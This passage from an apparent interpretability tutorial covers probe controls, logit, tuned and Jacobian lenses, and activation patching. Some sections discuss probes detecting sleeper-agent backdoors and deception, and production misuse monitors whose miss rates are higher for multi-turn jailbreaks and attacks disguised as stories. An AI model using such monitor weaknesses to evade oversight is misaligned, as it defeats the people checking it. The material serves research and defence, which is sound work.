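Finally, she tests the probe on examples she held back. Some papers report accuracy, and others report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold somebody uses. If she compares 32 layers and reports the best, she should choose the layer on a third set of examples, because the highest score is partly luck.

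### Has the probe just learned the task?

The activation at a word's position usually reveals which word it is. A flexible classifier with enough examples could therefore memorise that "the" is a determiner and "table" a noun, and score well on parts of speech even if the model had computed nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

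These are their results for three probes on ELMo's first layer, each trained on about 40,000 sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units had the highest accuracy, by a tenth of a point. But it also got 92.8 percent of the random tags right, so its 97.3 percent on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe did almost as well on the real tags and was much less able to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity and hardly affected accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain it, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

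Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would raise a probe's accuracy there for reasons unrelated to grammar.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that a control task gives "love" the same tag every time, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the task is unlike language and is best solved by pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74 percent on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective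 probe in the study. Comparisons with randomly initialised models had suggested the opposite. The reason may be that a pretrained model is good at helping a probe learn new labels, including meaningless ones. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. With K possible labels, each label takes log₂K bits without compression. If they share a trained probe, a label takes only −log₂ p(y | h) bits, which is close to zero when the probe assigns the correct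 label a probability near one.

Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, though, so the message has to make up for that. In the simpler of the two versions that Voita and Titov tested, Alice sends a small first batch uncompressed. Both of them train a probe on it, and Alice uses this probe to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

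L = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i+1 | its activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first batch and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i batches. If a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern, later batches compress well and the total is short. Memorising arbitrary tags gives a long message, because nobody can guess a word's tag before seeing it.

At ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without any context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3 against 93.7 percent). The message for the random tags was still far longer, at 302,000 bits against 173,000. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave those tags a shorter message. Which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy also changed with the random seed, while message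 length clearly separated the two layers.

The batches roughly double in size, so fitting all the intermediate probes takes about as much computation as one ordinary fit, and it needs no further runs of the language model. Description length therefore suits researchers with little computing power, provided they compare only description lengths of labels for the same examples.

### Probes on random networks

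Another control keeps the labels but replaces the network with one that has random weights. If a probe does equally well on that network, the language model's training cannot explain the score.

Probes can score well even on layers with random weights. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, and a part-of-speech probe still reached 95.7 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent on the trained model and 91.3 percent on the word vectors alone. Even a random layer mixes in information about neighbouring words, which helps with grammar. The difference was clearer in message length, which was 294,000 bits for the random layers and 192,000 for the best of the trained layers.

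*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted emotions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. In the version for probes, a researcher fits the same probe to the trained network and to B random ones, and computes

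p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

In a test using 100 random copies of BERT and 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, the test found a difference only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and the random versions kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance. By the final layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on the random versions, so the trained layers had added information, but much of the information about location was already in the word vectors.

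BERT may still contain information about sentiment. Even an average of random word vectors depends on which words are in the sentence, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The test measures what training added, and with only 1,000 sentences it could easily miss a modest contribution. The test also multiplies the number of forward passes, although 20 random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05. For 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens on the 8-billion-parameter model used above, this takes about 11 minutes at the assumed GPU speed.

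Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often judge an autoencoder's features by having a language model describe each one and checking how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features from random networks often score about as well on this test as features from trained ones. But *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, found that most measures based on labelled data did favour the trained model, and that linear probes on random models were usually much less accurate. Whether a random network can match a trained one therefore depends a lot on the task, and researchers can only find out by comparing the two.

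### Correlated and idle information

A probe can pass all of these tests and still detect the wrong property. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that detects word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A control task does not rule this out if the trained network encodes frequency. The researcher has to think of the likely shortcut and build a test in which it no longer works.

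*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers had higher AUROC on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone could not explain their performance.

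A successful probe may also find information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. They trained some of the networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe was right 82.8 percent of the time on one of these networks, and 82.9 percent of the time on the same kind of network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. The probe's training and test sets had no tense-related words in common, so memorising words cannot explain the result.

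Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which the researchers had taken from an earlier, general-purpose model. When they started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63 percent in both cases, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In a second experiment, the networks had to compare the first letters of artificial strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random later in the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, and more accurately in bigger networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information their task doesn't require.

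These networks are tiny by current standards, but Claude's fluent continuation of the Spanish passages did not depend on the "Spanish" direction in the lens, which suggests that large models do the same. To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, the researcher has to remove or change that information and see whether the output changes.

### Why a failed probe proves little

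A probe may score low because the information is absent or because the probe has the wrong form. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find which word each word depends on grammatically. Their simplest probe got 89.0 percent right, and one with a hidden layer got 92.3 percent. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. This gain is hard to interpret, though, because the probe with the hidden layer did even better on the control task (93.0 percent).

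*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, gives a clearer example. Its basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. On very long prompts, mostly code with a harmful request inserted somewhere, the probe missed 99 percent of the attacks, because averaging diluted the few suspicious tokens among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. Another version took the highest point of a running average of the same linear scores and missed only 1.7 percent, so the activations did contain the information that the basic probe had failed to detect. However, false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5 to 13.6 percent.

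Too few labels, or a badly chosen layer or position, can also make a probe miss a property. A researcher reporting a negative result should at least show that her probe finds a similar property that she knows is there.

### When decodability is enough

A detector only has to tell cases apart, so its users may not care whether the model itself relies on the same information.

Barez and colleagues describe an early success from 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a sign that the year was 2024. They built a difference-of-means direction from simple contrasts, such as the assistant answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. None of the examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the direction separated triggered from normal inputs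 with an AUROC above 99 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Deception that a model picks up in ordinary training may not stand out as clearly.

By 2026, companies had put probes to work on real traffic. Kramár and colleagues' results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. They compared their selected probe, which computes weighted averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest, with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier:

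| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Long-context attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| New red-team attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. On this measure the probe is slightly worse, but it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It does worst on attacks that build up over several turns and on new attacks that another model disguised as stories. The best method was a combination in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8 percent of prompts to Flash. This had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

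The study also suggests that smaller projects should focus on how they combine tokens rather than on repeated training runs. Training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best typically reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas the best way of combining tokens beat simple averaging by 3.9 points.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report even better results for a probe on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a memory from one token to the next. They trained it on a million labelled chunks of conversations in which Beam or another model worked as an agent. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, while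 the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7 percent.

That comparison favours the probe. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model, scored each chunk in a single call, using a prompt based on the company's cyber policy. The probe was trained on labels from a more elaborate procedure, which also labelled the test data. On isolated requests from an outside benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. With 10,000 labelled chunks, a simpler probe without memory did about as well as the full probe, so the extra architecture needs more data than that to make a difference.

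The probe does around 1/65,000 as much arithmetic as Beam, but it still slowed the service down, partly because the system held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8 percent when the probe shared a GPU with the model, and by 0.6 percent when it had a fifth GPU to itself. For a researcher with one GPU and no users waiting, the overhead is negligible. A linear probe on the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8,000 operations per token, a two-millionth of what the model uses.

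False alarms are a bigger problem. The probe flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. If one session in a thousand were harmful, that rate would produce more than five false alarms for every real case, even if the probe caught every harmful session. This is why a second, more careful check is so useful. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may be relying on a shortcut in the test data rather than identifying malicious content.

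Changes in the data remain the main weakness of probes. One possible remedy is to limit the probe to part of the information in the activations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) had models adopt various personas and extracted the main directions along which their activations differed. Probes for deception and sycophancy that used only these directions generalized better to new datasets than probes that used the full activations. This may be because the full activations contain many more dataset-specific details that a probe can pick up.

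### Is probing mechanistic interpretability?

Barez and colleagues say that probing alone generally doesn't explain how a model computes anything. They recommend probes for generating hypotheses and for checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, but want causal experiments before anyone claims that a model uses what a probe finds. Kramár, Nanda and colleagues judge probes by how well they catch attacks at a given cost. They found by testing that their probes failed on long prompts, and fixed the problem by changing how the probes combined tokens, without working out how Gemini represents an attack.

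The two positions are closer than they sound. Barez and colleagues present the sleeper-agent probes as a legitimate use because the aim was detection. They object to evaluating a model's safety or alignment from probe results, and the evidence supports this objection. A probe that detects nothing may have the wrong form, or may not have been trained on the kind of case that matters. Alfano and colleagues tested only misuse by people and leave open whether a probe would still work on a model that was trying to evade it.

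## What does a lens reading show?

A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance, whereas a lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so it can reveal things nobody thought to label. Suggestive words are easy to find in that ranking, though, and what they indicate depends on how the lens maps the activation to the vocabulary.

### Three formulas

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Its full formula includes the model's final normalisation:

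logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ),

where norm rescales the vector before the unembedding. The result is what the model would have output if all the layers after ℓ had added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on lenses, tried this on the spider question with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. After "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lower layers gave continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

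The logit lens works only if the earlier layer writes "spider" in roughly the direction that the unembedding reads as "spider". Nothing in training requires this. The tuned lens corrects for this with its fitted matrix and offset:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(A_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p_final ‖ p_ℓ), where p_final is the model's output distribution and p_ℓ is the lens's. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match.

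The Jacobian lens, from July 2026, uses a matrix of average derivatives:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with reading W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ).

The average runs over prompts, positions t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Each entry of J_ℓ gives the average change in one number of the final vector per unit change in one number of the earlier vector. Because later positions count, a direction can score highly for a word that the model would say only several tokens later. With a ready-made lens for the same Gemma model, *J-Space* found "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything relevant. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognise dangerous requests, warns against treating such a reading as a prediction of the next token. The reading shows what the model could say if the occasion arose.

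Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of the activation with one row of W_U·J_ℓ. A Jacobian lens therefore amounts to a set of linear probes, one for each token in the vocabulary, built without labels.

### Why regression and an average derivative give different answers

The tuned lens is a form of regression. It predicts the model's output from an activation, using anything in the activation that improves the prediction. Suppose the last position holds a copy of "spider" that no later layer reads, because the later layers get the animal from an earlier position. If x is the unused copy, u the original and y the output, then x = u and y = u. A regression of y on x finds a slope of 1, even though the derivative ∂y/∂x is zero because changing the copy doesn't affect the output.

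Regression also tends to skip steps that the model uses. If activations containing "spider" usually lead to "eight", a map trained to predict the output will probably learn to turn the first into the second. An average derivative is less likely to do this, because pushing an activation slightly towards "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" in many contexts, but more likely to say "eight" only where somebody is asking about legs. Averaging over unrelated text keeps the first effect and mostly removes the second. Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the paper publicly, adds that a tiny push leaves the later nonlinear steps almost unchanged, so they compute little that is new from it.

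There is a special case in which the two approaches agree. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and some output g depended only on the activation h, then Stein's lemma would give

E[∇g(h)] = Σ⁻¹ · E[g(h)(h − μ)].

The left side is the average derivative and the right side is the slope of a least-squares regression. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this result to motivate its template lens for whole words, but notes that neither condition holds exactly. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the output also depends on other positions, as in the example of the unused copy. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) studies how nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations bias the Jacobian lens's approximation of the best possible readout.

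The Jacobian lens falls between reading and intervening on the causal ladder. A derivative is the effect of a very small intervention, so fitting the lens collects causal information. But applying it is only a reading, because the researcher changes nothing on the prompt she is studying and the derivatives come from other prompts. If "spider" ranks first, the activation contains a lot of a direction that generally makes the model more likely to say "spider", but that direction may not affect the answer on this prompt. The formula also multiplies the whole activation, which is not small, by a slope that holds for small changes.

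### Early layers and frequent words

Readings from early layers are the least reliable. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied lenses to four open models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B, as the models continued Wikipedia passages. In the early layers, the logit lens mostly ranked rare tokens first. They think this is because rare tokens make up most of the vocabulary, so a lens that fails to decode the activation will usually rank one first.

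The tuned lens gave nearly the opposite result. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of its top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language, such as "the", compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80 percent of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues concluded that models begin with a statistical guess and refine it as they take in context.

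The guesses could also come from the lens. The offset b_ℓ is the same for every input, so a tuned lens can learn to favour common words without using the activation. Gupta and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They compared the average probability that the lens gave each token with the model's average at the final layer. The two matched closely, whereas the logit lens gave frequent tokens much too little probability. They also retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in Pythia's early layers. Finally, they argued that a biased lens would favour frequent words at every layer, and theirs did not.

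Gurnee and colleagues reached a different conclusion on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the matrix A_ℓ was nearly the identity, and once they removed the offset, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. The tuned lens's whole advantage at these depths therefore came from the offset, which is the same for every input.

Gupta and colleagues' first check cannot distinguish between these accounts. A lens that had to give the same distribution for every prompt would minimise its training loss by giving the model's average output, and it would then pass the check perfectly. The argument about later layers isn't decisive either, because a lens needs its offset less when the activation contains more useful information. The retraining result is harder to dismiss, although the two teams studied different models. Removing the offset from the lenses that Gupta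 and colleagues used would be a direct test.

On either account, "the" at layer 2 gives very little information about the particular prompt, but the disagreement does affect claims about the order of processing. Gupta and colleagues report that words like "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 and content words nearer layer 20. If a fixed offset puts "the" at the top of most early lists, the top word will match the answer in early layers whenever the answer happens to be "the". A researcher can check for such an offset by applying the lens to activations from unrelated prompts and seeing whether the list changes.

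The evidence for the tuned lens in middle layers is better. Gupta and colleagues took activations from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and pasted them into runs on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they pasted at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they pasted beyond a certain depth. They had used the tuned lens to predict that depth as the first layer at which valid answers filled the top ranks. The prediction matched in three of the four models and failed in Llama 3 8B, where the disallowed answer "neutral" also ranked highly.

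### Letting the model do the decoding

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, replaces the matrix with the language model itself. Barez and colleagues describe an example with the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The researcher runs the model on this prompt and overwrites the activation at the question mark with the one she wants to read. The examples make the model likely to repeat whatever is there, so its continuation serves as the reading, which can be several tokens long.

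Barez and colleagues point out that Patchscopes puts a foreign activation in the middle of a prompt, which never happens in training, so the output may distort what the activation represents. The remaining layers also process the activation further, so the output may contain a conclusion that the model had not yet computed when the researcher copied the activation.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared Patchscopes with the logit lens on 8,864 steps of written-out reasoning from three models. At each step, they asked whether the activation already favoured the correct final answer. The two methods agreed on 75.6 percent of steps at middle depth. On the rest, only Patchscopes found the answer. Li and colleagues therefore regard the logit lens as conservative, meaning that it misses answers but seldom reports one that Patchscopes doesn't find.

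That is reasonable, but a failure to decode can hardly explain the disagreement in the final layers. Agreement there was no higher, at 74.7 percent, even though the logit lens at the last layer is just the model's own next-token prediction. More likely, the methods measure different things. A model partway through a sentence about its calculations may be about to write "therefore" while its activation still contains the answer. Patchscopes can extract that answer, but the next-token prediction will not show it.

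In the same study, a tuned lens classified at least 99.2 percent of steps the same way as the logit lens in each of four tests. This agreement is limited support, because both lenses predict the next token and would miss the same cases. The comparison also covered only one kind of content, a known answer, so it doesn't give an error rate for concepts in general.

### How the Jacobian lens compares

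Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, covering two-step facts, word associations, other languages, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. Every intermediate step was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They read each lens at one chosen position and counted a success if the intermediate token was among the top k at any layer, for a range of values of k.

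The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and associations but large for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token was unlikely to show anything else.

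One example went through "color", "Mars" and "red". The Jacobian lens showed all three in that order. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before 58 percent of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent onwards. A researcher who relied on the tuned lens might conclude that the model had the answer before it had identified the planet.

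The lenses differ most in the middle of the network. These are the typical patterns on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Common words, mostly from the offset | Noise |
| 38–58% | Mostly fragments | The eventual output | Intermediate steps begin to appear |
| 62–92% | Many intermediate steps | The eventual output | Intermediate steps |
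| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

The logit lens therefore performs better than its reputation suggests, and Gurnee and colleagues call it very useful in practice. According to Nanda, much of the Jacobian lens's advantage on these tests comes from including later positions, because versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. He adds that the tests may understate the Jacobian lens's benefit in the middle layers, because a success at any layer counted and an intermediate step often persists into later layers, where the logit lens can find it too.

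These tests measure how often a lens finds a word known to be relevant, but not how often it produces a plausible word that is irrelevant. Another experiment provides some evidence on the latter. Claude was told to think about something while copying out an unrelated sentence. When it was asked to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", though none of these words appeared in Claude's output. Without such an instruction, the target words practically never reached the top of the lens's ranking.

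But telling the model to ignore a topic also made the topic appear more often than giving no instruction did, and mentioning a topic could have nearly as much effect as asking the model to concentrate on it. So if "bomb" appears in the lens reading after a prompt about bombs, it may show little more than that the model has read the prompt.

### Limits of a vocabulary

All three lenses rank single tokens. The Jacobian lens therefore shows "prompt injection", a kind of attack hidden in the text that a model reads, as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that the two belong together. The ranking also doesn't show how the tokens relate to each other, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe one spider with eight legs or eight spiders.

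The vocabulary also affects what researchers find. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. When Nanda's team fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous lines, such as a line of verse that could have been ordinary prose. They became much less common when extra text made the context clear. The team considers this finding preliminary but suspects that English-language models do something similar. If so, a lens on a model without such tokens could not show it with a single token.

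Names cause a more ordinary version of the same problem. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tests whether an AI agent that gives way to the majority in a group of agents still represents its original premise. It scores each name by the best rank among the first tokens of its significant words, leaving out tokens shared by two names it needs to tell apart. Names with more words still get more chances to rank highly, so comparisons should use names with similar numbers of words.

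Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to miss some concepts and to produce false positives, and would like more data on how often each happens. He also doubts some of the evidence that Claude represents foreign text in English. English tokens may have larger vectors, which would make their scores vary more and put them at the top more often. He recommends the lens for generating hypotheses and considers it less useful for confirming them, which seems right. Gurnee and colleagues themselves report readings they could not interpret, and don't know whether these were noise or real content they failed to recognise.

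### The GPT-2 replication

In September 2026, a small independent replication on an Intel Mac found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied with the logit lens at the other.

The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top next-token prediction on 60 new prompts. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked it in the thousands, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. The logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd throughout. The code seems to have been correct, since replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly and the gradients matched direct measurements to about one part in a million.

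In the original paper, Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They attribute this to the lens's purpose. On the spider prompt, a lens that ranks "spider" first is working as intended, but it fails a test where the correct answer is "8".

A second test, which covered tokens further ahead, is more worrying because the Jacobian lens averages over effects on later positions and so might be expected to do relatively better there. At layer 9 of the small model, it gave each of the next five tokens in the text a log-probability about 8 to 9 units lower than the logit lens did, a difference of at least a few thousand times in probability. On the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 units for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth. However, most tokens in ordinary text are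 words like "of" and "has", so this is still a test of prediction. Neither test measured whether the lens finds unspoken intermediate steps, which is its purpose.

The fit used only 30 sequences, versus the paper's 1,000, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Refitting with 150 hardly changed it, and 10 prompts were enough for a good lens on Claude. Which positions were included mattered much more. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400. The first few positions often have unusually large activations, so Nanda's team left out the first four. Even with this improvement, the Jacobian lens did worse at every layer.

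The size and type of model may matter too. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so a correction had less to fix. Models this small may also do little multi-step reasoning within one forward pass, leaving few intermediate steps to find. Gurnee and colleagues list the behaviour of smaller models as an open question. The *J-Space* example suggests that the Jacobian lens can be useful at 4 billion parameters, but it uses only one prompt. For a model the size of GPT-2, it makes sense to start with the logit lens and switch to a Jacobian lens only if it does better on a test with known intermediate steps.

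### How a useless lens can score well

In the replication, both lenses end with GPT-2's own final step, which adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the input. These amounts correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens start with an advantage. Subtracting them worsened the right token's typical rank at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. Much of the apparent success at that layer had come from the fixed amounts. The comparison between the lenses stayed the same.

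An attempt to simplify the Jacobian lens shows that a lens can score well while barely responding to the text. Setting all but the largest 1 percent of the entries in J_ℓ to zero made the lens score better at 7 of the 11 layers than a lens that did respond to the text. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged mainly to two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are always unusually large. The simplified lens produced nearly the same list of common tokens for every prompt, and it scored well because common tokens are often the right answer.

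A fixed list of tokens sorted by frequency makes a good baseline for any lens. If the lens scores barely higher than this list, its score provides little information about the activations. It also helps to count how many different tokens the lens ranks first across varied prompts, and to read some of them.

### What to write after a reading

If a logit lens shows "spider", a researcher can report that the token was decodable at certain layers and a certain position. With a Jacobian lens, she can add that the activation contains a direction that, averaged over other text, makes the model more likely to say "spider". Neither reading is enough to show that the model was thinking of a spider or that it used the spider to find the answer. Supporting the second claim requires an intervention, such as the swap with "ant".

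How she found the word also matters. Ten tokens at each of 32 layers and 100 positions make 32,000 entries, and someone who looks through that many will usually find one that fits her theory. A reading is much stronger evidence if she chose the word, the layers and the position beforehand, and checked that the word stays low on similar prompts where it shouldn't appear. If she found it by browsing, she can treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new prompts. She should also report which lens she used and which model it was fitted on. For its main results on Gemma, *Silent Dissent* refitted the Jacobian lens on the instruction-tuned version, because the ready-made lens had been fitted on the base model.

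A blank reading proves much less, because the concept may have no single-token name, or it may be at another position or in an early layer that the lens cannot read. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether Claude's early layers lack content that the model could put into words or hold it in a form that the lens misses. When they approximated activations with the roughly 25 most relevant token directions, these accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance. The rest could include a lot of content that never appears in a list of words, although variance isn't the same as information.

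A model may also use information without the word for it appearing in the lens readings. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked it to predict the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readings. When they asked what part of speech would follow, "adjective" or a related token appeared at three positions in the same passage. Claude respected the grammar both times. Steering can also work along directions for which lenses show nothing.

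Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found a similar gap in a model whose units he had designed to be easy to interpret. Most units in its feed-forward layers (the equivalent of MLP blocks) responded selectively to their inputs, but only about half had outputs that decoded to a recognisable category of words. The rest tended to carry abstract concepts through the middle layers. A tuned lens revealed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier than the logit lens did, so a second lens is worth trying when the first shows nothing. If the second also shows nothing, a probe trained on labelled examples can test for the property directly, even if the property has no name in the vocabulary.

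## What does patching a model component show?

Activation patching can show that changing an activation changes the output, which a probe or lens reading cannot show. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard test case. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object and the name that appears only once.

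Wang and colleagues built such prompts from 15 templates with random names. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

### One patch, step by step

The researcher starts with the clean prompt above and a corrupted prompt that changes one word, so that it ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes John. She runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves (caches) its activations. Then she runs the clean prompt, overwrites the output of one attention head with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. She compares the logit difference, still measured as Mary minus John, with that of an unpatched run. She repeats this for every head to search the whole model.

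Wang and colleagues made this replacement for four heads together: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. The clean logit difference was 3.55 in this experiment, and the patch brought it down to −3.16. The corrupted prompts are ordinary sentences of the same type with the names' roles exchanged, so their logit difference should be about −3.55. The normalised effect is the change divided by the largest change to be expected:

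(3.55 − (−3.16)) / (3.55 − (−3.55)) = 6.71 / 7.10 ≈ 0.95.

A score of zero would mean the patch had no effect, and a score of one would mean it had as much effect as changing the prompt. Replacing the outputs of four of the 144 attention heads therefore had nearly as much effect as replacing the word.

A patch can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates components that deal with the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark. Neither patch would find a component that only registers that the answer should be a place.

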